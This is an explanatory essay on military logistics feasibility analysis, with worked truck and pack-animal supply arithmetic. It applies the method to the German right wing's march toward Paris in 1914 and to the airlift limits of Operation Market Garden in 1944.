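# Logistics feasibility analysis: military plans that outran their supplies, and the same test applied to AI scenarios

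## What does a logistics feasibility analysis calculate?

A logistics feasibility analysis compares what a military plan consumes, place by place and day by day, with what the available transport can deliver. In February 1917, for example, Frederick Maude, the commander of the British army in Mesopotamia (now Iraq), told the War Office in London what four infantry divisions and one cavalry division needed each day. He listed 500 tons of rations, forage and fuel, 100 tons of mail, canteen goods and other stores, and from 10 tons of ammunition up to 120 in heavy fighting. Ian M. Brown reports these figures in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The advance up the Tigris to Baghdad therefore required 610 to 720 tons of supplies a day, delivered to a front that kept getting further from the port.

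Throughput is the quantity a road, railway, port or truck fleet delivers in a day. The railhead is the last point supply trains can reach, and wagons or trucks carry the load forward from there. Living off the country means taking food, fodder or fuel from the territory an army crosses. An operational pause is a halt in an advance while supplies, railways and depots catch up. The US Army needed one in Iraq in 2003 because it was short of trucks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Russia's Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia's Advance*.

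The binding constraint is the scarcest input, which limits the pace of the whole plan, and people often look for it in the wrong place. Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977), an influential history of military logistics, gives an example from the Axis supply crisis in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Van Creveld thought the trouble began after the ships had unloaded. Everything for an invasion of Egypt had to go by truck along a single coast road from Tripoli or Benghazi, and the Axis had too few trucks and spare tyres, according to the historian Sean Manning's summary in Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*. Other accounts tend to focus on the convoys from Italy and the British aircraft on Malta that attacked them. If van Creveld is right, another convoy would mostly have added to the supplies waiting at the ports.

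### From daily need to a limiting distance

The US Army has written the procedure down. The Department of the Army's *Transportation Reference Data* (1997), a field manual for transport staffs, breaks it into seven steps, and the first five are the analysis proper. Planners map where the supplies are and where they must go, forecast requirements, determine what the transport can carry, balance the two, and then look for shortfalls and "critical points", meaning ports, railheads and transfer points where congestion would choke the entire network. (The remaining steps are coordinating the plan and distributing it.)

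Staffs look up many of the consumption figures in tables and graphs. *FM 101-10* (June 1941) gave American officers one graph for the tonnage of food and fuel and another for converting tons into trucks. The Department of the Army's *Extracts of FM 101-10-1/2, Vol 2* (1987) has separate tables for water, bulk fuel and the ammunition that each type of weapon needs per day.

The breakdown by type matters because some needs are steady and others jump. By early 1916 the British in France had learned that an infantry division needed twenty railway wagons of supplies every day, regardless of the fighting. Five carried rations for the men, nine carried forage and oats for the horses, one carried petrol, and five carried coal, mail, ordnance, vehicle spares and miscellaneous goods. Headquarters had to plan ammunition separately because no standard load could cover it.

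Fuel needs are easy to underestimate if planners look only at how far a tank can drive without refuelling, because tanks also burn fuel while manoeuvring in combat or idling. The US Army therefore plans fuel in "days of supply" and ignores nominal range, as the army officer Alex Vershinin explains in *Feeding the Bear* (2021), a War on the Rocks article on Russian army logistics. The same unit applies to stocks. A force that sets out with three days of supply can operate for three days without deliveries, or longer if some get through.

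Next comes the capacity of each link in the chain.

- **Port.** For the first year after the British took Basra, ocean-going ships there anchored in midstream and unloaded into barges. Gangs then had to land the cargo, sort it and store it before anything could go upriver, so the port held back the campaign until the War Office built docks and depots.
- **Railway.** Planners multiply the wagons they send off each day by the number of days a wagon takes to go out and return, and add a tenth for repairs, peaks and delays. A longer line therefore needs more rolling stock for the same daily tonnage.
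- **Railhead.** Soldiers have to receive the cargo, sort it, repack it for particular units and store the surplus at safe distances, since much of it can explode. Vershinin allows one to three days just to set this up.
- **Road.** In the forward combat zone, the Department of the Army credits a concrete road with 8,400 short tons a day (a short ton is 907 kg), a gravel road with 3,400 and a dirt road with 1,600. A long spell of bad weather takes 20% off the concrete road and 90% off the dirt one, which leaves 160 tons.

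The troops receive the smallest of these figures, or whatever the trucks can carry if that is smaller still:

delivery = minimum of (port, railway, railhead, road, trucks)

A force that needs 1,000 tons a day and depends on the wet dirt road gets 160 tons, whether it owns 200 trucks or 2,000.

The trucks' contribution falls fastest of the five terms as an army advances. The analyst therefore computes it at increasing distances from the railhead to find where delivery drops below need. The force can keep operating indefinitely up to that distance, but beyond it the force uses up its stocks.

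### The truck calculation

The formula for a truck fleet has two lines:

deliveries per day = trucks × load × whole trips per day

trips per day = working hours ÷ (loading + unloading + 2 × distance ÷ speed), rounded down

Vershinin calls his version "simple beer math". He gives drivers a 12-hour working day and leaves the rest for maintenance, meals, refuelling and sleep. Loading takes an hour, unloading takes another, and the trucks average 45 mph. A round trip to a point 45 miles away therefore takes four hours, so a truck can make three trips a day. The table applies his assumptions to an invented force that needs 1,000 tons of supplies a day and has trucks that carry 5 tons each.

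| Distance from depot | Round trip | Whole trips per day | Trucks needed for 1,000 tons a day | Tons a day from a fleet of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 hours | 3 | 67 | 1,005 |
| 90 miles | 6 hours | 2 | 100 | 670 |
| 180 miles | 10 hours | 1 | 200 | 335 |

An army with just enough trucks at 45 miles thus loses a third of its throughput at 90 miles and two thirds at 180. The loss comes in steps because trips are rounded down to whole numbers. On these assumptions, a driver can no longer make a third trip just past 45 miles, or a second just past 90. Beyond 225 miles, a driver cannot get out and back within the working day.

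The Department of the Army's formula uses the same round-trip time but keeps the fractions instead of rounding down, so the 180-mile case comes out at 1.2 trips a day and 167 trucks. Keeping the fractions seems reasonable where a second crew can take over a truck when the first crew's shift ends, but too generous where one driver has to do everything. The manual's own exercise assumes two ten-hour shifts.

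The inputs affect the answer more than the rounding does. Suppose that broken roads and traffic cut the average speed to 15 mph. The round trip to a point 45 miles away then takes eight hours, so each truck manages only one trip and the force needs 200 trucks instead of 67. On short routes, loading takes most of the time. In the manual's exercise, trucks shuttle between a port and a transfer point 10 km away at 24 km/h. Each round trip takes 50 minutes of driving and two and a half hours of loading and unloading, so better cranes would help that fleet far more than a better road.

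Breakdowns increase the number of trucks needed. The manual assumes that 84.7% of vehicles are fit for work on a given day, which raises the 180-mile requirement from 200 trucks to 237. The share has been much lower in some real campaigns. The American army in France in 1918 ran vehicles of 219 makes and models, each with its own spare parts, and at times during the Meuse-Argonne offensive half of the available trucks were down for servicing. At that rate the force needs 400 trucks. It needs 500 if 60% have broken down, which is roughly the proportion that historians give for the German army's trucks by the Battle of the Marne in 1914.

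The formula also leaves out the trucks' own fuel. The manual lists a cruising range of 350 miles for the M923, a common 5-ton cargo truck, so the truck would need to refuel during the 360-mile round trip to a point 180 miles away.

An army can still advance past mile 46 while its stocks last. Suppose the force supplied by the 67 trucks starts with three days of supply, or 3,000 tons. At 90 miles it receives 670 tons a day, 330 fewer than it needs, so its stocks last about nine days. At 180 miles the shortfall is 665 tons a day and the stocks last about four and a half days. A commander may well decide that four days at 180 miles are enough to win. If he is wrong, he has to halt until the railhead moves closer or cut his troops' use of food and ammunition.

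### When the transport eats the load

Trucks burn only a modest part of what they carry. Draught and pack animals eat a much larger share, and for most of history this limited how far supplies could travel over land. Bret Devereaux, a historian of the Roman army, gives figures in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series on his blog. A pack mule carries about 130 kg and eats about 2.25 kg of barley a day if it can also graze, or 6.75 kg of barley and hay if it cannot. It would eat its entire load in 57 days at best and about 20 days at worst. Boats avoid this problem, but they need a river or coast that runs in the right direction.

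One might expect that an army could go as far as it liked by adding mules. The arithmetic rules this out:

days of endurance = (food the soldiers carry + mules × load) ÷ (soldiers' daily rations + mules × daily feed)

When there are few mules, each extra one adds a good deal to the number of days the supplies last. As mules are added, the soldiers' share of the consumption shrinks, and the result approaches but never exceeds load ÷ feed, the 57 or 20 days that a mule could last alone. Wagons carry more per animal, but adding them also brings diminishing returns. ACOUP cites Kenneth Chase's calculation for thirty infantrymen who find no food on the way but have grass for their horses. One wagon doubles their range from 120 miles to 240. Reaching about 400 miles takes six wagons, and doubling the range again would take more wagons than men. Water is even harder to carry in sufficient quantity.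 A soldier needs about 3 kg of it a day, compared with 1.36 kg of food, so armies generally could not go where there was none.

Donald Engels built this reasoning into a model of a whole campaign in *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army* (1978). Roger Bagnall (1980) sets out the model's two general limits in a review of the book. An army without motor vehicles could draw provisions overland only from within four days' travel, because on a longer round trip the porters and animals would consume as much as they could carry. The army could also carry no more than seven to ten days' provisions, however many pack animals it had, and fewer in desert, where it had to carry water as well.

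Engels then checked each of Alexander's marches against these limits, given the terrain, the climate and the food that each region could have supplied. Ancient writers say almost nothing about supplies, so he started with these regional conditions and used the texts for confirmation. This method sometimes settles a dispute, such as the ancient sources' disagreement about how Alexander returned from the oracle at Siwah, in Egypt's western desert. Engels argued that a march straight across the desert to Memphis was impossible and that the army must have returned along the coast, and Bagnall found the argument conclusive.

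Bagnall thought that Engels overestimated the size of Alexander's army, partly by making no allowance for losses where the sources give no casualty figures. Engels's principles hold for an army of any size, but several of his conclusions depend on how many had to be fed. Bagnall also saw a risk of a mechanistic history in which supply explains every decision, though he thought Engels had mostly avoided it. Devereaux still calls the book the standard reference, but "dated and not without problems", and is puzzled that it uses American Civil War rations as a guide to Macedonian ones. Assuming water and grazing along the route, he puts the practical maximum an army can carry at about a month and a half of supplies, several times Engels's figure. It is well established that such a limit exists, but estimates of it depend on assumptions about mules, loads and grass.

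### What changed between 1870 and 1914

An army that moves on foot and by horse can feed itself by living off the country, as long as it keeps moving. Van Creveld observed that when such armies ran short, they tended to press on into districts they had not yet stripped and seldom fell back towards their bases. They got into trouble when they had to stop, for a siege for example, and used up the food nearby. Ammunition was a minor part of the supply problem. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Prussian army fired 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 rounds per gun, less than it had carried when it set out, so it needed no ammunition trains from home.

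That was over by 1914. High-explosive shells could destroy guns, so armies needed replacement guns and spare parts as well as ammunition. Conscript armies had also grown much larger relative to the populations around them. And armies could no longer replace their losses with what they captured. A soldier in 1800 could cast his own musket balls, but a German with a 7.92 mm Mauser could not use captured British .303-inch cartridges. The British in France fired 3.4 million metric tons of shells over the war, according to Brown in 1914-1918-online. No decision-maker had foreseen such rates, and all the major powers suffered supply crises, such as the shell shortages of 1915. A staff that tested its war plans in 1913 against consumption rates from 1870 would have approved plans that could fail at the actual rates.

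According to an American forecast, the US army in France would have needed 92,000 metric tons of supplies a day, or 23 kg per man, if it had reached its planned 4 million men. Before the railways, the rule of thumb for a soldier's food was about 1.4 kg a day.

Devereaux dates the break to the railway, which let armies receive far more supplies over long distances and so adopt ways of fighting that used them all up. Van Creveld dates the dependence on supply later, to the decades after 1870. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since the Prussians had railways in 1870 but could still fight without a steady flow of shells along them. Food supply changed least. The Germans took most of their food from the countryside in France in 1914 and in the Soviet Union in 1941, but they could not get shells, spare parts or enough fuel that way. Manning cautions that van Creveld's model is verbal,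 with numbers used for illustration, and draws largely on Western Europe, while Engels's model is arithmetical.

A horse-drawn army that lived off the country got into difficulty when it stood still, whereas an army that depends on shells and fuel delivered by rail does so when it moves away from the tracks. Planners for the second kind of army therefore mainly need to track its distance from the railhead.

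### What the result can mean

In joint planning, where the US armed services plan operations together, planners formally test whether a course of action is adequate, feasible and acceptable, among other criteria. "Feasible" means that the force can accomplish the mission within the limits of time, space and resources. Much of the answer comes from the transport calculation. A plan can pass that calculation and still be bad, because it doesn't cover whether the troops would win the battle once they arrived.

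An analysis can call a plan impossible only if supplies would fall short under any plausible inputs, as they would on the desert march from Siwah to Memphis. That verdict applies only to the transport available at the time, which can change. Between January and April 1916 the British tried to relieve their besieged garrison at Kut, on the Tigris, and failed, largely because their supply line could not sustain a big enough force that far upriver. Over the following months they built up the port at Basra and brought in river craft, railway material, animals and trucks. They took Kut in February 1917 and Baghdad two weeks later.

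More often, the analysis finds that the force can reach its objective only if it stops on the way while engineers repair the railway and depots fill. Whether the pause defeats the plan depends on why the plan needed speed. Vershinin came to this kind of conclusion about a large Russian offensive beyond the former Soviet rail network. The pause was a serious objection there because the plan relied on finishing before NATO could reinforce.

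The remaining possibility is that the plan works only if a named assumption holds. Two hundred trucks can supply the invented force at 180 miles, provided that they average 45 mph, that all of them run, and that the road can carry the traffic. Planners can check each assumption before the campaign begins by timing a convoy, counting the trucks under repair or surveying the road. If half the trucks are under repair, the force receives only 500 of the 1,000 tons it needs each day.

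## Could the German right wing of 1914 have been supplied as far as Paris?

In August 1914 Germany sent most of its army against France, hoping to win there in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which it expected to mobilise slowly. France had fortified the common border, so the German right wing, made up of five armies, went round the fortifications through neutral Belgium and Luxembourg. The idea came from Count Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed Germany's war-planning body, the General Staff, from 1891 until the start of 1906. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, altered the plan and carried it out. Alexander von Kluck's First Army, on the outer edge of the right wing, had the farthest to march, so it is the hardest test of whether the wing could be supplied.

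### From Aachen to the Marne

Schlieffen's memorandum of the winter of 1905–06 extended the right wing as far as the mouth of the Somme and then took it round Paris from the west and south. *The Schlieffen War Plan* (Petersen 2008), a student thesis by a US Marine logistics officer, gives the First Army's march as nearly 400 miles (about 640 km) in 42 days. That averages only 15 km a day, but the army first had to assemble by rail and then wait for the capture of Liège, the fortified Belgian town that blocked the way west from Aachen. Its last forts fell on 16 August, which left 27 days and raised the required average to 24 km a day.

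The blog post *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* compares Schlieffen's schedule with the First Army's actual march. The table uses the post's dates and distances.

| Stage | Dates | Distance | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned: Liège to Brussels | 16–23 August | 100 km | 14 km |
| Planned: Brussels to Abbeville, by way of Lille | 23 August–1 September | 220 km | 24 km |
| Actual: Liège to Mons, by way of Brussels | 16–23 August | 155 km | 22 km |
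| Actual: Mons to Cantigny, by way of Cambrai | 23–30 August | 165 km | 24 km |
| Actual: Cantigny to the Marne (left wing of the army) | 30 August–5 September | 110 km | 18 km |

The familiar figure of 22 to 24 km a day is thus the blogger's own calculation, distance divided by days. As an average, it doesn't show halts or forced marches, but it agrees with the 22 km that the German field regulations of 1908 set as a normal day's march. The army had trouble sustaining that pace. According to the post, van Creveld saw the main problems as crowded roads early in the campaign and the strain of 25 days' continuous marching.

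On 23 August the First Army ran into the British Expeditionary Force at Mons. About a week later Kluck turned south-east to pass east of Paris instead of west. On 5 September his left wing reached the Marne, roughly 480 km from Aachen. The French and British counter-attacked, and on 9 September the German right wing began to retreat.

### Feeding 84,000 horses

*The wheel that broke*, the chapter on 1914 in van Creveld's *Supplying War*, gives figures for the growth of conscript armies. France could call on just under 500,000 trained men in 1870 and more than four million in 1914, although its population had grown by less than 10%. The German army had also grown, and its baggage had grown faster than its manpower. In 1866–70, an infantry battalion went to war with 20 transport horses and four wagons or carts. By 1914 it had 48 horses and 15 vehicles, and its share of the regiment's machine-gun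 company added about 29 horses and four vehicles, nearly quadrupling the number of horses.

The most quoted figure about the campaign is the nearly two million pounds of fodder that the First Army's 84,000 horses needed each day. Petersen takes it from page 124 of van Creveld. That is just under 24 lb per horse, which is plausible. An unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare puts the standard ration at about 22 lb (10 kg) and the army's daily total at 840 tons, or 1.85 million lb, which is consistent with "nearly two million". The same article puts the daily rations for the army's 260,000 men at 555 tons, so the horses' fodder weighed about 50% more than the soldiers' food.

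These weights are for dry fodder. Horses that live on green fodder need far more, about 25 kg a day each, according to a blog post marking the fortieth anniversary of *Supplying War*. The post takes the figure from studies of seventeenth-century armies. At that rate, the First Army's horses would have needed 2,100 tons a day. An army can use that much only if it cuts the fodder near the horses.

Petersen also cites an estimate from Richard Brooks's *Atlas of World Military History* (2000) that a German army corps needed 300 tons of supplies a day. We can check this against the ration figures. A typical corps had 44,600 men and 16,250 horses, according to *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*. At the First Army's rates, the men would have eaten about 95 tons a day and the horses about 163. That leaves some 40 tons for ammunition and everything else, which looks reasonable for a day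 on the march but low for a day of heavy shelling.

Other figures in the thesis are less reliable. Petersen gives the two outermost armies about 940,000 men in total but puts the First Army at nearly 250,000, which would make the Second Army almost three times as large. His figure of nearly 600,000 for the force that squeezed past Liège is much closer to what two such armies would have had.

The closest thing to a first-hand account is *Movements and supply of the German First Army during August and September* (Kuhl and Bergmann, 1929), a treatise by two retired generals. Hermann von Kuhl had been Kluck's chief of staff and Walter von Bergmann his quartermaster. Petersen does not list the treatise among his sources, and none of his notes leads back to it, so his fodder figure rests on van Creveld alone. Kuhl was also hardly a neutral witness. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross,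 2014) reports that by the end of 1920 he was claiming that Schlieffen's plan "inevitably would have led to victory" if the army had kept to it.

### The gap behind the army

The railways worked extremely well up to the frontier. The mobilisation plan called for 11,000 trains, and a single corps needed 280 of them to reach its assembly area. Beyond it, the Germans depended on Belgian and French track. Van Creveld thought they were counting on four lines to supply the five armies of the right wing, although he noted that no exact details survive. One line, through Liège, Louvain, Brussels and Cambrai, had to serve the whole First Army and part of the Second.

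Schlieffen expected demolitions and created a corps of railway engineers to repair the track behind the advance. But the Belgians, French and British wrecked railways and bridges faster than the engineers could mend them, so the railheads fell further behind. By the time of the Marne, the armies east of Paris were about 100 km from the nearest railhead, and the horses needed a week for the round trip, according to the historian David Stahel. It may have taken longer. Petersen says that supply wagons normally covered twelve miles (19 km) a day, and at that rate the 200 km round trip would take ten and a half days. The infantry marched 22 to 24 km a day, so it was outpacing its wagons even before they had to go back for another load.

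Wagons could have carried little of what the army needed across such a gap. A heavy horse-drawn column had 62 wagons and carried about 54 tons, judging by the comparison in *TRUCKS*, a page on a website about the German army of 1914. The First Army's men and horses together ate about 1,395 tons a day, or 26 column loads. If each round trip took a week, the army would have needed about 180 columns on the road, with some 11,000 wagons, whereas an entire corps had 2,550 vehicles of all kinds. The teams would also have eaten part of the cargo, since two horses on full rations eat 140 kg in a week, about a sixth of a wagon's load.

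Motor columns were much better, but Germany had few of them. A standard column had 17 trucks with trailers, carried 102 tons at an average of 30 km/h and had to refuel after 100 km. A 200 km round trip means almost seven hours of driving, so the truck formula in the previous section gives one trip a day for each truck. Fourteen columns, or 238 trucks, could have brought up the First Army's food and fodder if no trucks had broken down. With 60% out of action, the army would have needed almost 600. *TRUCKS* estimates that Germany requisitioned about 2,000 trucks on mobilisation, for eight armies.

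Petersen gives that 60% breakdown rate by the time of the Marne, citing Brooks's atlas. He credits the fodder figure to van Creveld, so the two numbers come from different sources. The causes he lists for the breakdowns are believable. Drivers worked around the clock, had accidents when they were tired, and could not get spare parts. Headquarters often lost touch with the convoys and had to send staff officers to find them.

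In practice the trucks mostly carried ammunition. According to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, a page on the same website as *TRUCKS*, ammunition took precedence over petrol as well as food, so drivers frequently could not find fuel for the trucks that were supposed to haul the ammunition. The supreme command also controlled ammunition stocks centrally and, Petersen writes, was at times unwilling to release them as they ran down.

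The First Army therefore had to find most of its food and fodder on the way. It was crossing rich farmland at harvest time, and the men did fairly well, but the horses did badly. The General Staff had made almost no arrangements to feed them and had left this to field commanders. When the troops ran out of suitable fodder, they fed their horses green corn, which made them ill. Some artillery horses reportedly died before crossing into Belgium.

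The cavalry suffered most. Each division was supposed to draw supplies from a particular army corps, but the divisions moved between armies so often that they had to beg from whichever corps was nearest. Two weeks into the offensive, one cavalry unit had to halt because it lacked supplies and ammunition, and commanders pulled a whole cavalry division out of the line because its horses were starving and exhausted. Horse-drawn guns also fell behind.

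Nobody knows how many horses the right wing lost. The Reichsarchiv, the official archive whose historians wrote up the war in the 1920s, could not find one cavalry division's records of sick or lost horses. According to an unsigned Weapons and Warfare article on the Marne, the 22nd Infantry Division reported losing about 30% of its horses, mostly to exhaustion, colic, sores and bad shoeing. The article does not make clear what period the figure covers, and the division belonged to the neighbouring Third Army, so the figure is at best a hint of what happened to Kluck's horses.

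### Did shortages lose the battle of the Marne?

The claim that supply defeated the Germans in 1914 can mean that shortages lost the battle of the Marne, or only that they weakened the army that fought there, or that the army would soon have had to stop even if it had won. These claims need different evidence, but accounts of the campaign often shift from one to another. Petersen calls logistical inadequacy "the strategic failure of the plan" in his summary, but on his last page he describes logistics as a contributing factor in the loss of speed and momentum.

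Van Creveld claims that the German advance would have had to stop even if the Germans had won the Battle of the Marne, because the railheads could not keep up, the horses lacked fodder and everyone was exhausted. He does not think they lost the battle for lack of supplies. Stahel goes further, describing the right-wing armies as disastrously short of ammunition and treating planning and supply as instrumental in the failure.

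Shortages are unlikely to have decided the battle, because an army that had run out of shells or food could scarcely have fought for four days as Kluck's First Army did. When the French attacked his flank from Paris, Kluck pulled his corps back across the Marne by forced marches and counter-attacked. By 9 September his troops were gaining ground. They retreated because the move had opened a gap between the First and Second Armies, and the British and French were advancing into it.

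There is much better evidence that shortages weakened the army, though nobody has measured by how much. Tired horses meant fewer guns in action and less scouting by the cavalry, when Kluck badly needed to know what the French were assembling near Paris. But he was short of troops for other reasons too. The First Army had left a corps behind to watch the Belgian army in Antwerp, and Moltke had sent two corps from the neighbouring armies to East Prussia. The drop to 18 km a day after 30 August is weak evidence of a supply crisis, because the blogger who calculated it attributes it to the scale of the fighting.

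Van Creveld's claim is about something that never happened, so it depends on the calculation, and the figures above support him. At 100 km from the railhead, the First Army could not bring up its own fodder by any means it had, and each further day's march would have added about 20 km to that distance. Whether that would have mattered depends on the French. If their army had collapsed on the Marne, the Germans could safely have paused while engineers repaired the line through Cambrai. If it had retreated southwards in good order, a pause of several weeks would have given it time to recover, and Germany would have had to keep its armies in France while Russia attacked in the east, which the plan was meant to prevent. On balance, the First Army could reach the Marne mainly by living off the country, and it could probably have entered Paris if nobody had been defending the city, but it could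 not have continued the campaign beyond Paris without stopping.

As the Germans marched away from their railheads, the French fell back towards the centre of an intact rail network and used it to move large reinforcements to the threatened flank. A supply calculation that covers only the attacker leaves out the defender's advantage.

### Which plan failed?

After the war, a group of former officers argued that Schlieffen had left a winning plan and that Moltke had spoiled it by weakening the right wing. Ehlert and his co-editors call them the "Schlieffen School". Its members included Kuhl, Wilhelm Groener, who had run the field railways, and Wolfgang Foerster, later director of the army archive. Georg Wetzell, a former chief of operations at the supreme command, replied that Moltke had improved the plan. Critics like him struggled to get their views heard, partly because the Reichsarchiv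 restricted access to the files.

Schlieffen's original plan would have required feeding a bigger army over a greater distance, which is a problem for the Schlieffen School's view that it would have worked. A stronger right wing would have meant more horses depending on the same roads and the same four railway lines. Each extra corps would have added 2,550 vehicles and about 300 tons a day to the load. Schlieffen's route west of Paris was also about a third longer than the march to the Marne.

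In 1956 the historian Gerhard Ritter published the memorandum itself, with its maps, in *Der Schlieffenplan*. He argued that Schlieffen's plan was not a reliable way to win, but he was more interested in politics than in transport. He regarded Schlieffen as a pure military technician and put most of the blame on the German government, which had accepted the plan without objecting or even discussing its consequences.

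In his 1999 article *The Schlieffen Plan Reconsidered*, Terence Zuber, an American historian and former army officer, argued that there had never been a Schlieffen Plan in the usual sense and that the officers of the 1920s had invented it to excuse their defeat. His best-known evidence is that the memorandum required 96 divisions, while the army had 72 in 1906. Zuber reasoned that a general would hardly write a war plan that relied on 24 divisions that did not exist, so Schlieffen must have been making a case for a larger army.

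Terence Holmes, a British scholar, answered that the memorandum did describe a real plan. He argued that Schlieffen wanted to beat the French well before Paris, and that the army would march round the city only if the French fell back. Holmes later criticized Moltke over the missing divisions, arguing that Schlieffen had worked out how many troops the full sweep needed and that Moltke took the same route in 1914 without them, which left his right wing too weak and too exposed beside a fortified city.

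Gerhard Gross, a German military historian, argued against Zuber in *There Was a Schlieffen Plan*, his chapter of the Ehlert volume. He had evidence that Ritter lacked. Allied bombing destroyed much of the army archive at Potsdam in 1945, but some records surfaced after the end of East Germany, and the volume prints nearly 200 pages of deployment plans for 1893 to 1914. Most specialists now agree with Gross and Holmes that a plan existed, but they credit Zuber with prompting the search, which showed that Schlieffen had been more flexible than either his admirers or his critics supposed.

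This dispute doesn't change the supply calculation for the 1914 march, which actually took place, but it does affect how much blame Schlieffen deserves. If Zuber is right, Schlieffen never meant to launch the offensive and can't fairly be blamed for failing to plan its supply. If Holmes is right, Schlieffen knew he needed a much larger army, which makes his failure to explain how it would be fed more serious. The extra twenty-four divisions, or about twelve corps, would have needed some 3,600 tons of supplies a day.

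### Why the plan went ahead

Schlieffen planned the railway deployment in great detail but said very little about what would happen after the troops got off the trains. He expected them to live off the conquered country, and the right wing to make "very great exertions". He did see that ammunition would be a problem, and in an essay published in 1909, after he had retired, he stressed the value of motor vehicles for carrying it. Petersen reports van Creveld's judgement that Schlieffen faced a conflict between strategy and logistics and put strategy first.

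Moltke took supply more seriously. After 1906 he ordered several supply and communications exercises, which confirmed his belief that the arrangements for the western offensive were inadequate. He then had officers trained in the technical side of war, improved the supply system and set up the heavy motor columns. Petersen cites the essay collection *Makers of Modern Strategy* (1986) for the view that without these preparations the army would not even have reached the Marne.

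One of Moltke's changes probably made supply harder. Schlieffen had intended to march through the southern Netherlands, but Moltke decided to leave the Dutch neutral, writing in 1911 that a hostile Holland in the army's rear could be disastrous. The First and Second Armies therefore had to pass through a corridor twelve miles wide at Liège. The historian Paul Kennedy argues that this bottleneck caused supply problems that the armies could have avoided by using the roads and railways of the southern Netherlands. His argument assumes that the Dutch would have left their bridges standing, although the Belgians had destroyed theirs.

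The most striking claim about what the General Staff knew is also the least secure. According to Petersen, Moltke had Groener study the plan's supply and transport problems, and the results "presumably" made Moltke aware that it had little chance of success. Petersen gives no source for this. He also says Moltke ordered the study on taking office in 1906, and calls Groener the head of the railway section, which he did not become until 1912. Groener spent the 1920s insisting that Schlieffen's plan would have won the war, so he may have found serious difficulties without concluding that they were fatal. The exercises are better evidence that Moltke knew of the problem, but they do not show that anyone had told him the plan was impossible.

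Moltke kept the plan partly because Germany faced a war on two fronts and its generals did not believe it could win a long one. Any plan that allowed several weeks for repairing railways would have given up the speed that was supposed to make victory possible. Schlieffen's reputation also made his idea harder to question, and Moltke offered no alternative. In 1913 the General Staff stopped updating its plan for sending the main army east, which left the western offensive as the only one ready for use.

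William O'Neil, an American defence analyst, treats the case as a failure of decision-making in *The Plan That Broke the World* (2014). He asks why intelligent, experienced men staked their country on such poor odds. That seems a better question than whether they could calculate what the army needed, since the General Staff knew how many horses an army had and how much they ate, and had watched fodder run short in 1870–71. Hew Strachan, a historian of the war, found that it never worked out how to supply a fast-moving campaign and ignored the consequences. It ran war games every year and could have used them to test the supply of the right wing. The exercises that Moltke did order led him to buy trucks, when they might have led him to ask whether the offensive should go ahead. Few people outside the General Staff could have raised that question, because the army did not share its deployment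 plans with the navy or the Foreign Office.

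## Did Operation Market Garden fail for lack of supplies and transport?

By September 1944 the Allies had advanced far beyond their railheads, as the Germans had in 1914. They had landed in Normandy in June, broken out at the end of July and chased the German army across northern France. Some units were now near the Dutch and German borders, with their depots up to 500 miles behind them. On 10 September General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, approved a plan by Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who led the British and Canadian armies, to cross the Rhine before the Germans recovered. Operation Market Garden began a week later and ended on 25 September without securing the last bridge it needed.

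In Market, the airborne half of the plan, three divisions and a Polish brigade would land by parachute and glider and seize the bridges on the way north. The American 101st Division would take the bridges over the canals around Eindhoven, the American 82nd those over the Maas at Grave and the Waal at Nijmegen, and the British 1st those over the Lower Rhine at Arnhem. In Garden, the ground half, the British XXX Corps under Brian Horrocks would drive up one main road from the Belgian border, relieve each division in turn and go on to the IJsselmeer, a large lake in the north. The US Army historian Charles MacDonald explains in *The Decision To Launch Operation MARKET-GARDEN* that success would have outflanked the West Wall, the fortifications on Germany's frontier, and put the British in position to advance across the north German plain. The main prize was the Ruhr, Germany's largest industrial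 district.

Transport problems in the air, on the road or at the ports could have caused Operation Market Garden to fail. The shortage of aircraft seriously hurt the operation at Arnhem, and relying on a single road made every other delay worse. The shortage of ports and trucks mostly limited what the Allies could have done next.

### Aircraft for half the corps

Flying in the whole airborne corps at once would have taken 3,790 aircraft, 2,495 to carry paratroopers and 1,295 to tow gliders, according to WW2 Today's *Aspects of Arnhem*. Lewis Brereton, the American general in charge of the Allied airborne forces, had enough for 16,500 men, about half the corps. The US Air Force officer Jennifer Fox (1994), in *Lessons Learned from Operation Market Garden*, counts 1,545 troop carriers and 478 gliders, with 16,500 paratroopers and 3,500 men in the gliders. The two accounts differ on whether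 the 16,500 includes the glider troops, but either way the fleet had to make several trips, because carrying the whole corps at once would have taken about two and a half times the 1,545 aircraft Fox counts.

The air commanders allowed one trip a day, so the landings had to take at least three days even in good weather. Bad weather delayed the Polish brigade's jump, planned for 19 September, and most of its paratroopers landed on the 21st.

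The British division at Arnhem suffered most. It landed on open ground six to eight miles west of the bridge. Only part of the division arrived on the first afternoon, and one brigade had to stay to guard the landing grounds for the next day's aircraft. The other set out for the bridge, and about 740 men reached it and held the northern end. Fog in England delayed the second day's takeoff until late morning, and by the time the reinforcements had landed and assembled, the Germans had closed the roads into the town. The men at the bridge held out until 21 September. Some 2,400 soldiers escaped across the river on the night of the 25th, but nearly 2,000 had died and almost 7,000 were taken prisoner.

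Critics often ask why the aircraft did not fly twice on the first day. A second trip would have saved little time compared with the plan. The second group could hardly have landed before late afternoon, and it then had to assemble and collect its equipment, so the division would not have been ready to fight at full strength until dawn on the 18th. The planners expected the second day's aircraft early that morning anyway. Because fog delayed those aircraft, a second trip on the first day would have saved most of a day in practice.

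A book extract reprinted in Weapons and Warfare's *Browning's briefing* goes much further, arguing that the problem was too little airlift and that landing the British division in one go would almost certainly have brought success. That seems too confident. The division would have had about twice as many men to send to the bridge before the Germans reacted, and it might well have held both ends. But it would still have had to hold them with paratroopers' light weapons and limited ammunition until XXX Corps arrived.

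The commanders seem to have concluded that spreading the landings over several days was a mistake. When Brereton and his colleagues planned the next airborne crossing of the Rhine, in March 1945, they were determined to deliver both divisions in one lift. Martinez, in *Operation Market Garden and Modern Airborne Insertion*, judges that the airborne part of Market Garden succeeded even though the operation failed. That is fair if success means getting more than thirty thousand men to Holland, but at Arnhem the number of men there on the first day mattered more than the total.

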